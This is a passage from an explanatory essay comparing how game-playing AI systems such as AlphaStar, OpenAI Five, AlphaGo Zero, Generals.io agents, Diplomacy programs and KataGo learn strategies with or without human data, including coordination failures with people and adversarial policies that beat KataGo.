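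Human players changed their style most clearly in response to the earlier one-against-one bot. Dozens of professionals practised against it, and Blitz said that everyone had adapted to its fast pace. They may have copied the bot because its approach was better, or sped up to survive against faster opponents. OpenAI's account was written ten months before the match against OG, so it can't show whether professionals later adopted or rejected the full program's way of sharing gold.

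### Comparing the two programs

The programs differed in much more than their use of human games.

| | AlphaStar, December 2018 | AlphaStar on the ladder, 2019 | OpenAI Five, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games in training | Yes | Yes | None |
| Other human guidance | Incentives to use particular units | Rewards for following human build orders | Shaped reward, scripted purchases |
| View of the game | All visible units at once | Through a camera | All available information at once |
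| Speed | Superhuman bursts in combat | Capped at 22 actions in five seconds | Reactions of about 80 milliseconds (June 2018) |
| Best candidate for a new strategy | Extra workers | Unusual overall style | Early gold for supports |

AlphaStar's extra workers and OpenAI Five's well-funded support heroes are the most plausible new strategies here, because people could try both without superhuman reactions. Only the support heroes are possible evidence about learning without demonstrations, and the shaped reward may partly explain that strategy. AlphaStar's Stalker armies are weaker evidence of a new idea because they benefited so much from fast control. OpenAI Five's use of the enemy's safe lane is evidence that a self-taught program can arrive at a strategy people already know.

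The strongest description of inhuman play, Schwimer's "unimaginably unusual", refers to AlphaStar, which learned from human games. OpenAI Five learned without them but mostly used strategies that Dota players recognised. This contrast doesn't show that learning from human games makes a program more original, because the two programs played different games, had different rewards, and were described by different people. OpenAI also fixed parts of its program's strategy in advance, which left less room for unusual play.

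## Experiments that add or remove human data

Researchers can isolate the effect of human games by training the same program with and without human data. DeepMind ran versions of this experiment in Go and StarCraft II and got opposite results. In Go, the self-taught program became the stronger player, while in StarCraft II, the version without human data ended up weaker than the game's easiest built-in computer opponent.

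### AlphaGo Zero and its human-trained twin

The human-trained version of AlphaGo Zero learned from games on KGS, an internet Go server. It learned to give a probability of 1 to the move the human player chose, while AlphaGo Zero's network learned to match the move probabilities from its own search. After 72 hours of training, the human-trained version predicted 60.4% of the moves in a test set of KGS games, higher than any previously published score.

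The network trained on expert games was the better player only at first. Silver and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning takes only a few hours longer and produces a much stronger player in the end.

AlphaGo Zero learned from moves chosen by its own search, which improved during training, while the moves in an archive of human games are fixed. The comparison network was trained to imitate the archive and had no RL afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that self-play works better than imitating the archive, but leaves open whether a program that starts with the archive and then switches to self-play ends up weaker or plays differently.

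Silver and Hassabis make a stronger claim in DeepMind's announcement, writing that the new method is more powerful because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The best test of this claim is the comparison with AlphaGo Master, the version that started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, close to the 87% win rate predicted by their ratings of 5,185 and 4,858. But Master's handcrafted features and fast trial games could also have held it back. Master had also won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, so starting from human games evidently did not limit it to human strength.

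AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that beat Lee Sedol is even weaker evidence, because AlphaGo Zero had a better network. To measure this advantage, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same self-play games. A newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and combining the separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions into one added about 600 more. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above the version that beat Lee, so network design could account for most of its lead.

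### Human games in AlphaStar's training

DeepMind used human games at every stage of AlphaStar's training. It started with 971,000 replays by players in the top 22% of the StarCraft II rankings and trained one network for each race to predict the player's next action. It then trained these networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games, this further training raised the network's win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96%. Before any RL, the three networks had an average rating of 3,699 on the public ladder, higher than 84% of human players.

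While learning to imitate, each network also received a summary of what the human player had built in that game. The summary listed the first 20 units and buildings in order, then every type of unit, building and upgrade that appeared in the game. DeepMind left the summary blank 10% of the time, so the network learned to play both with and without a plan to follow.

RL started from the imitator's parameters, and a KL penalty throughout training discouraged the agent from departing from the imitator's policy. The main agents were also rewarded for following a summary drawn at random from the human replays. For the opening, the reward depended on the *edit distance* between the lists of what the agent and the person built, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. If the person built A, B, C and D, and the agent built A, B and D, the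 distance would be 1. For the rest of the summary, the reward depended on how many entries differed. Each kind of reward applied with a probability of 25%, and in some games the agent received no summary and could choose its own strategy.

To deal with strategic cycles, DeepMind trained the agents in a *league*, a growing collection of current agents and saved copies of earlier ones. A main agent played 35% of its games against the latest agents and most of the others against saved copies, with harder opponents chosen more often. An opponent that the agent beat with probability x received a weight of (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive constant. With p = 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beat half the time would appear 25 times as often as one it beat 90% of the time.

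The league also contained *main exploiters*, trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and *league exploiters*, trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat. After adding a copy of itself to the league, a main exploiter always returned to the imitator's parameters, and a league exploiter did so a quarter of the time. New exploiters therefore kept entering the league with human habits, even late in training.

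Vinyals and colleagues illustrate why they relied so heavily on human games with an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so RL will train it to avoid them before it has learned to use them well. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of suitable actions needed to build aircraft and use them effectively, but human replays show the agent how it can be done.

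### AlphaStar without human games

An *ablation* removes parts of a system to find out how much they matter. Vinyals and colleagues compared five versions of AlphaStar, from one with no human data to one with the imitator, the KL penalty and the build summaries. They converted a rating gap of d points into a win probability with the cumulative normal distribution, Φ(d/400), so a lead of 400 points means an 84% chance of winning, compared with 91% on the usual Elo scale.

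| Version | Rating | Implied chance of beating the version above |
|---|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 | |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 | 98% |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1,020 | 58% |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 83% |
| The same, with build summaries as well | 1,540 | 64% |

A bot that does nothing has a rating of 0, and the game's "Very Easy" bot has 418. The version without human data would therefore lose to the Very Easy bot about three times in four and beat the inactive bot only about 65% of the time. These conversions from ratings to win rates are approximate. The formula gives the imitator an 80% chance of beating the Elite bot, but its measured win rate was at least 87%.

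Imitation accounts for the largest gain, which fits the theory that random exploration rarely completes a long plan. In the next two rows, starting RL from the imitator added only 84 points, while adding a penalty for departing from human play raised the rating by another 380. The second gain is surprising because one might expect such a penalty to limit what the agent learns.

Vinyals and colleagues think human data helps because it keeps the agents practising many styles. Without it, an agent could get better at one style, forget the others, and then lose to opponents who play differently. The penalty might also help by preventing harmful changes to an already competent policy. Ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

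The ablation used one map, Protoss-versus-Protoss games, and main agents without exploiters. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the strongest version raised its rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Some of that gain may also come from human data, because the exploiters kept restarting from the imitator.

Each run was also limited to 10^10 steps, about 5% of a full training run. In full training, each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps per second for 44 days, or 1.9 × 10^11 steps. A StarCraft II game takes thousands of actions, so 10^10 steps is at most a few million games. That was not enough to learn to beat an opponent meant for beginners. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go after a similar number of games, 4.9 million in three days, but it also used search to improve each move it learned from. The ablation doesn't show whether AlphaStar would have learned without human data if it had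 trained 20 or 1,000 times longer.

The choice of test opponents slightly favours programs trained on human data. The opponents were early agents from the full league and agents trained to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as an early attack with cannons. DeepMind's agents learned human habits from the replays, so a program trained on human games would have met similar opponents before. This can't explain a rating below the Very Easy bot's, but it could matter if the ratings were closer.

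### Variety and novelty

Human data can preserve variety while discouraging novelty. A program that must stay close to human play may keep using 20 human strategies and never find a new one. Without that constraint, a program may abandon 19 of those strategies and settle on the remaining one, which people already know.

*An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a small-scale reimplementation of AlphaStar and argues that too much human data made the original program likely to imitate people instead of exploring new strategies. The paper offers this as a criticism of AlphaStar's design but does not test it with an experiment, and the final performance of its own small version was poor. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) also warns that demonstrations can bias RL towards human-like play, but notes that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level only with their help.

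StarCraft Commander, a program similar to AlphaStar, provides some evidence on both sides (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021, *SCC*). It learned from 105,034 human replays and then trained by RL in a league. Like AlphaStar, it received rewards for following human builds and a KL penalty for departing from human play. It played only one race, Terran, and trained by RL on a single map. In June 2020, it beat two champion professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each.

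Against TIME, it built a large force of Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight on the ground, and used them in their landed form. Wang and colleagues say that people seldom use this strategy and that some players began to adopt it after the match, but they don't give counts from human games before or after. If their account is right, a program can find a strategy that is rare among people despite having three incentives to play like them. Superhuman control probably doesn't fully explain its success, since both professionals praised its long-term management of the economy but thought its handling of units could still improve.

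The same program also failed to rediscover a common human strategy, the *reaper rush*, in which a Terran player attacks very early with reapers, fast raiders that can jump up and down cliffs. The exploiters started from an imitator trained on human games, but they had great difficulty discovering this attack and carrying it out well when rewarded only for winning. Wang and colleagues solved this by starting new exploiters from the current main agent and rewarding them for following a particular human build. The main agents then learned to defend against the rush, even when people played it.

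The reaper rush suggests that starting from human games is not enough to preserve the full range of human play. The imitator had seen many strategies, but the exploiters could learn a rare one well only if RL rewarded it often enough. Even AlphaStar's repeated use of human builds did not guarantee variety in its public games. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes another reimplementation, analyzes the units AlphaStar built on the ladder. In games between two Zerg players, AlphaStar's Zerg agent seems to have relied on just four kinds of unit: Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. *TStarBot-X* cautions that the sample might reflect a bias in AlphaStar's training, but suggests that a single policy has trouble staying diverse in this match-up.

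### A later success from scratch: Generals.io

A program can learn a long game with hidden information without using human games, despite what the StarCraft II ablation might suggest. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) give an example in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, though Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II.

Generals.io is an online strategy game on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells. Each player starts with a base called a *general*, takes over more cells to build an army, and wins by capturing the other player's general. Players see only their own cells and the ones next to them, but a scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each side has. Neutral castles produce extra troops, but capturing one uses up 40 to 50 troops. Each player gets one move every half second, so a program can't win by making more moves than a person.

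The program started from random parameters and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward for land, troops or castles. In a normal game, the generals are at least 17 steps apart, so two players moving at random would hardly ever capture one. Straka and colleagues therefore began with generals only 2 to 6 steps apart, where random moves lead to wins often enough for the program to learn from them. They increased the distance each time the program won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random, up to a final range of 17 to 28 steps.

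This curriculum gives a beginner enough wins to learn from, as human games did for AlphaStar. It does not show the program how anyone plays, but it is still a form of human help. The researchers also chose which facts about earlier turns the program should remember, such as the location of the enemy general once the program has seen it.

The program trained for seven days on four graphics processors. During a two-month test on the public ladder, it came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18. The second result is less certain because the lower confidence limit for the program's win rate is only 51%. The first opponent, whom the community regards as the best player ever, did not find a reliable way to beat it in 256 games.

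### The predecessor that learned from people

*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes Straka's earlier program for the same game, which started with human demonstrations. He downloaded 347,000 replays and kept 16,320 games involving strong players. A network trained to imitate them reached roughly the top 150 on the ladder. Self-play then took it to the top 100, but it always ended up with the same extremely aggressive style of gathering its army and attacking. Players who could defend well and build a lasting advantage beat it.

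Straka added reward shaping to broaden the program's play. Each position s received a score φ(s), which was higher when the program had more land, troops and castles than its opponent. Moving from s to s′ earned an extra reward of φ(s′) − φ(s). These rewards add up to the last score minus the first, so if the score at the end of the game is set to zero, the total extra reward from any position s onwards is −φ(s), whatever the program does next. In theory, shaping therefore makes learning faster without changing which strategy is best.

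In practice, shaping changed the program's style. Depending on how much weight φ gave to land, troops and castles, one version expanded more, another hoarded troops and another favoured castles. All of them beat the version without shaping. The mathematical guarantee applies to the best possible policy, but real training stops before reaching it. The reward can influence which of many imperfect styles the program has reached by then. This supports the suspicion that OpenAI Five's shaped reward affected how it distributed gold.

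Straka then trained the program against a pool of three opponents with different styles, and it entered the top 25. The later program, trained from scratch, beat the first one in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a connection failure. This result does not show that human games had held the first program back, because almost everything else changed between the two programs too.

| | Predecessor | Program trained from scratch |
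|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imitation of 16,320 human games | Random parameters |
| Reward | Win or loss, then shaping | Win or loss |
| Training opponents | Earlier versions, then a pool of three | Latest version only |
| Part of the network that RL changed | Final layers | All of it |
| Training experience | 143 million steps | 260 billion steps |
| Simulator speed | About 3,500 steps per second | Over 40 million steps per second at its peak |

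The second program trained on about 1,800 times as much experience. Most of the first program's network also stayed fixed during RL, because its simulator was slow and updating the whole network barely helped. Its later play therefore still depended on features of the position that it had learned from human games. Because so little of the network could change, this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of human initialisation in general.

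Straka attributes the aggressive style to too little exploration. Attacking worked well enough that small changes away from it made the program worse, so it never reached the slower strategies that would have been better. On this account, the human games did not cause the aggression. An earlier StarCraft II program, TStarBot1, supports this view. It learned from games against the built-in opponents and came to prefer the Zergling rush, an early attack with cheap units. People beat it consistently once they noticed this preference. *TStarBots* (2018) suggests that the program favored the rush because the built-in opponents were too alike and simple random exploration seldom reached the advanced units.

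Learning programs may favor early attacks because these need only a short sequence of good decisions. A program can thus settle on a familiar human tactic, with or without human examples, if its training stops too soon or its opponents don't punish that tactic.

Straka and colleagues also tested the new program's reward more carefully, with four runs for each version. Programs with shaping were ahead by an average of 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training, but by only 90 after 48 hours. In a separate account, Straka describes the opposite pattern, with shaping slower at first and harmful later. The paper gives more detail, and its result fits the usual purpose of shaping better, but the disagreement makes firm conclusions about the reward unwise. Neither test compares starting from human games with a random start. Straka and colleagues have released their code, so somebody could make that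 comparison by starting the new program from the old human games and training it for another seven days.

### How the self-taught Generals.io program plays

Little of the evidence about the new program concerns its strategies. EklipZ, who wrote the best earlier handmade program for the game, said, "Its ability to flow army in complex situations is phenomenal." EklipZ was praising skill at something strong players already try to do, which isn't evidence of a new strategy.

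Straka describes one effect of the reward on style. A program that values later rewards less than earlier ones delays when it is losing, to postpone the penalty, and takes unnecessary risks when it is winning, to collect its reward sooner. The new program values a win equally whenever it comes, so it keeps looking for a comeback in bad positions and finishes won games safely. As with OpenAI Five's discounted rewards, the choice of reward could produce a distinctive style unrelated to the absence of human games.

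The researchers also looked for familiar ideas inside the network. Most of its parts had no clear interpretation, but one seemed to track where the hidden enemy general might be. After the armies first met and before the general became visible, this part focused most strongly on the correct 3 × 3 block of cells in 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. It was within one block in 79% of turns. Human players also have to infer the general's location from indirect evidence, so the program seems to have learned a skill that people use, without seeing them use it. The measurements don't establish that this part of the network affects the program's moves.

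### Stratego

In the board game Stratego, players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. Straka and colleagues cite two programs that learned the game by self-play with similar methods. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of top players in 2022, and a program by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, described in *Nature* in 2026, reached superhuman level. Strong play in games with hidden information therefore does not always require human demonstrations.

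The later Stratego program uses *magnetic mirror descent*, a method that includes a KL penalty mathematically similar to AlphaStar's. But AlphaStar's penalty discouraged departures from human play, while this one discourages sudden departures from the program's own previous policy. Because this reference policy moves with the program during training, a series of small changes can take the program far from where it started.

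Stratego would also be a good game for measuring how much a program's strategies differ from human ones. Each player arranges 40 pieces before the first move, so researchers could compare a program's arrangements with thousands of human ones without judging whether two mid-game positions are comparable. The programs' strength against people is not a measure of how unusual their arrangements are.

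### Comparing style as well as strength

For StarCraft Commander, Wang and colleagues compared 400 games that the imitator played against itself with 400 human games on the same map. For each game, they counted main buildings, workers and barracks, and calculated the share of units that were Marines, the basic Terran soldiers. The distributions had similar shapes. In both sets, for example, players most often built three main buildings and five barracks.

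This comparison was made before RL training, so it shows only that the agent had learned to imitate human play. Repeating it for the final agents would show whether they had moved away from human play despite the KL penalty. Repeating it for agents trained without the penalty would show how much the penalty had kept the final agents similar to human players. These counts would not capture differences in timing, scouting or how units are used.

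The AlphaGo Zero study compared the program with a twin trained on professional moves, but not with one that started from human games and then had the same self-play training. The AlphaStar ablation gives ratings for versions that used different amounts of human data but does not compare their strategies. The two Generals.io programs differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of human data.

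The experiments are much more informative about strength than about strategy. Human games helped enormously when AlphaStar had limited experience and rarely found a winning plan by chance. Go and Generals.io programs learned to play well without human games when they had enough games to learn from and either search or a suitable curriculum. A program may end up far from human play even if it needed human games to get started, or arrive at familiar strategies without them. To find out how often either happens, researchers would have to train several copies of one program with human games and several without, continue until they were equally strong, and measure the probability that a network trained on human games assigns to their moves.

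## Unfamiliar strategies against partners, adversaries and faulty rules

A program that trains by self-play plays only with or against copies of itself, so its training results measure how well a strategy works when every player shares the same habits. A strategy that looked excellent in training can fail badly with human partners, separately trained programs or opponents that look for its weaknesses, because they don't share those habits.

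### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in ascending order, and score up to 25 points. The team has a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. The game ends early if the team plays three cards out of order. Partners do better if a hint has a second meaning, such as when "these are blue" also means "play your newest card". Any code works as long as both players use it, so self-play can produce one that nobody else knows.

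To measure how much this matters, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. Each agent then played with a copy of itself and with the other agents trained by the same method.

| Training method | Average score with a copy of itself | Average score with the other agents |
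|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with copies are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict the failures in the last column. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

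Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called *other-play* and explain it with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If their choices match, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. In self-play training, an agent and its copy agree on one of the nine and score the full point. Two agents trained separately in this way will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, the only one strangers can single out, but self-play never settles on it because every other lever is worth more with a copy.

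The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable in the same way, so other-play relabels them at random for each copy in every training game. This stops the copies from giving one particular colour a secret meaning, but they can still develop other private codes. One agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. On identical decks, the other-play agent's team scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and lower in three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it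 only in their random starting point, so those scores were a poor predictor of its scores with people.

Neither agent learned from human games. Hu and colleagues report that the other-play agent used colour hints in a way that is unusual among experienced players but easy to understand, often to mark a card its partner should keep. A non-human convention can therefore work with people if they can guess what it means.

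### Collisions in Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. One agent learned by self-play, another by playing with a population of learning agents, and a third by playing with a model that imitated people. Carroll and colleagues had only about 16 recorded human games for each of five kitchens, and that model learned from half of them.

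Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitator earned more than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two.

The self-play agents often failed in simple ways. In one kitchen, they had learned to use only the top pot, so they waited there while their human partner filled the other one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected everybody to walk in one direction during a given part of the task, and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. The agents did less badly with real people than with simulated ones, probably because people learned to work around their habits.

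Carroll and colleagues explain why a self-taught program can beat people at Go but may be a poor partner for them. In a two-player zero-sum game, the program can plan for the opponent's best reply, and if the opponent makes a mistake, the program only does better. In a cooperative game, planning for a perfect partner is risky. In their example, a program chooses a path that earns 8 points if its partner responds correctly, but the partner makes a mistake and the program gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

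Human data may not be the only remedy. The imitator behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so its partner practises in a wider range of situations, which might help even if the imitator were nothing like a person. Carroll and colleagues doubt this explanation, partly because population training should also add variety but did not solve the problem. However, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained on a deliberately varied set of conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher on average with this agent than with an expert human partner. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it suggests that population training can work if the population is varied enough.

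A varied set of skilled training partners can still lack preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a population-trained agent whose human partner was trying to make tomato soup. The agent added onions anyway, which produced mixed soups worth nothing. The agents in its training population all maximised the score by making onion soup, so it had never trained with a partner who preferred tomatoes.

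### Diplomacy from scratch

The board game Diplomacy combines cooperation and competition. Seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 *supply centres*, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can move, hold, carry another unit across water or support any other unit, including another player's. In the *no-press* version, players can't talk, so they have to form alliances through their moves. Support is wasted unless it exactly matches the ally's order, so two willing allies can fail because each expects the other to lead the attack.

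Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games or reward shaping. They began with a two-player variant, France against Austria, which leaves nobody to cooperate with. DORA played 26 games against five leading players, including the top-ranked one, and earned 87% of the available points, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. Learning from scratch therefore worked well in a competitive game with an enormous number of possible moves.

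In tests of the seven-player game, one copy of a program played against six copies of another. In a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of supply centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squared numbers. Seven equally good players therefore average 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead.

| Single program | Score against six SearchBots | Score against six DORAs |
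|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – |
| Program that began with human games, then trained by RL | 36.3% | 3.2% |

Each program did badly when most players followed the other side's conventions. When Bakhtin and colleagues retrained DORA from a different random start, a single copy from either run also did badly, scoring only 3% to 8% against six copies from the other. Neither run had seen human games, so a difference between human and machine habits can't explain that result.

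Against six copies of the human-like agent DipNet, DORA scored 22.8%, well above an equal share, but SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents. Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019).

The program that began with human games had a useful starting point, but self-play gradually made it less suited to human-like opponents. Its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000, even though a fixed network trained on human games kept suggesting the moves it considered during training. When the suggestions could change too, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%.

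### Why a penalty for leaving human play helps

Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) replaced this fading influence with a permanent one. Their program Diplodocus plans with a KL penalty for departing from a policy trained on human games. As usual with such a penalty, the planned odds of one move over another approach their human-trained odds multiplied by exp(d/λ), where d is the difference between the moves' average rewards and λ is the size of the penalty. AlphaStar's designers used a similar penalty mainly to help AlphaStar explore and learn from less experience. In Diplomacy, the penalty also helps Diplodocus settle on conventions that people use.

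In the example of drivers choosing a side of the road, suppose people drive on the left 99% of the time, but a program's copies have drifted to doing so in only 40% of meetings. Driving on the right now earns an average of 0.6, and driving on the left earns 0.4. Without a penalty, the copies will learn to drive on the right and will later crash into human drivers. With λ = 0.1, the odds of choosing the left are 99 × exp(−0.2/0.1), or about 13 to 1, so the copies return to the human side. They lose almost nothing by doing so, because either convention earns the full reward once everybody follows it.

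If every copy already drove on the right, a copy's odds of choosing the left would be 99 × exp(−1/0.1), or about 1 in 220. A penalty of this size therefore has to take effect before the copies settle on another convention.

A program that always stayed close to human play would also copy people's mistakes. Diplodocus reduces this problem by choosing its own moves with a different λ from the ones it uses to predict other players. When it plans a turn, it assumes that players' values of λ range from 0.0001 to 0.1, so some follow human habits closely and others mostly pursue points. From the second turn on, it chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001. At that value, a move with a human-trained probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes as likely as a familiar alternative if it raises the expected score by only about 0.1 percentage points. At λ = 0.1, it would need to raise the score by 92 percentage points.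 Diplodocus can therefore depart from human play for a small gain, if the move is among the 30 or so it considers, while still predicting mostly human moves from others.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people: two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which had learned the best reply to the human imitator. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew that one player was a program but not which one.

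| Program | Average score (± standard error) | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Diplodocus-High's lead over BRBot is smaller than the standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. However, both Diplodocus versions clearly beat BRBot in a larger test among programs. One likely reason is that BRBot learned to exploit bad moves that the human imitator makes but a careful person would avoid.

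Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. They criticised DORA for attacking too many neighbours at once, and one noted that it didn't seem to allow for vindictive opponents. DORA would rarely have played against an opponent who retaliates even when it lowers their own score, because players in self-play are trained to maximise their scores.

One expert thought that some of Diplodocus-Low's moves were stronger than a person's would be and were moves "you would not expect from a human player". This is the best evidence from Diplomacy that a program penalized for departing from human play can still find non-human strategies, but the evidence is limited. Another expert, who reviewed different games, called the same program very weak.

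### How a poor player beat KataGo

In a competitive game, an outside opponent can win by finding strategies that self-play missed. DORA was better than top people at two-player Diplomacy, but Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in 90.5% of games. They copied DORA's networks and trained the copy further against a fixed DORA, so it learned only how to beat that one player. AlphaStar's training league included exploiters with a similar purpose. Such weaknesses are less surprising in a game with simultaneous moves, where opponents can exploit even slight predictability. They seem much less likely in Go, because it has no hidden information and its best programs are far stronger than any person.

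Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an *adversary*, a program that learns to beat one particular opponent, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random parameters and first faced early, weak versions of KataGo with little search, then stronger ones. During search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

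The successful strategy lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't treat the ring as in danger until it is too late to save it, and loses the whole ring. Wang and colleagues measured how much search helps by counting *visits*, the number of simulations KataGo runs before each move.

More search made KataGo less vulnerable to the adversary but did not remove the weakness. The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version with no search. It won 95.7% of games against a version with 4,096 visits, which is already much stronger than the best human players, and 72% against one with 10 million visits. In the first two results, KataGo had an added rule against passing too early.

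The adversary is bad at Go, so the results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the adversary. In the spinning-top account of games, such cycles should become less important near the top of the skill range, yet KataGo is part of one despite ranking far above all people. Its losses also show that it is far from an equilibrium policy, which no opponent could beat so consistently.

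Human experts have learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help, so this non-human strategy does not depend on machine precision. It also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, but it is only good against a particular kind of opponent.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

The developers of KataGo began training it on encircling positions in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from handwritten examples of the attack, and this later rose to a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the defended program no longer lost to the original adversary, but that they could train new adversaries to beat it.

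They also tried nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

| KataGo's defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
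| Nine rounds of training | Ring from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring from a new adversary | 512 | 81% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more, but didn't stop them. The new adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing power used to build the defended program. Unlike the other attacks, the gift attack led KataGo to give away two stones as if it could capture one back, although a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained with that rule and received a signal marking the forbidden moves.

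During the nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games when it had enough search. The next adversary won with a ring of a different size, or with different stones inside it, so KataGo seems to have learned the examples without learning the general idea. A person would see these rings as minor variations of one trick, and Tseng and colleagues think a novice could easily learn to defend against it.

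One possible explanation was that the design of KataGo's network made it hard to follow a large ring, much as AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly connect distant parts of the board. The program reached professional level, but encircling attacks beat it too. The researchers therefore suspect self-play, because a program that faces only an equally strong copy of itself may rarely encounter a player who builds such a ring and one who attacks it. A faulty way of judging whether groups are safe can then go uncorrected. This is plausible, but ruling out one type of network does not prove it.

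### What the attacks say about KataGo's understanding

KataGo usually plays well even in new positions, but the attacks show that some of its evaluations rely on patterns that normally accompany safe groups rather than on a rule that always holds. A person who knows that a group without enough space to live can be captured will apply this rule to a ring as well as to any other shape. KataGo misjudges rings, although it evaluates most groups more accurately than that person does.

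The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the adversary could play an enormous number of games against an opponent that never changed and look up how KataGo's network would respond in any position. Nobody has tested a professional this way, and doing so might also expose weaknesses. However, a professional who lost to the same trick twice would probably adapt, while KataGo's parameters stay fixed between training runs. Experts can also repeat the attack by hand, so the weakness isn't just a product of the adversary's special access.

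KataGo's unusual moves deserve more trust in common positions than in rare ones. KataGo has beaten a wide range of opponents, which is good evidence that its moves are sound in openings and other situations that come up often. Those wins are weaker evidence about rare positions that both copies of the program avoid in self-play, where a strange evaluation may be a discovery or a mistake that no opponent has exploited yet.

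### When the game itself is faulty

Some surprising strategies exploit a mistake by the people who built the game. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes OpenAI's experiments in which two teams of agents played simulated hide-and-seek in a space containing boxes and ramps. The agents received no reward for touching these objects, but competition between the teams led to as many as six distinct strategies. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push ramps against the walls and climb over.

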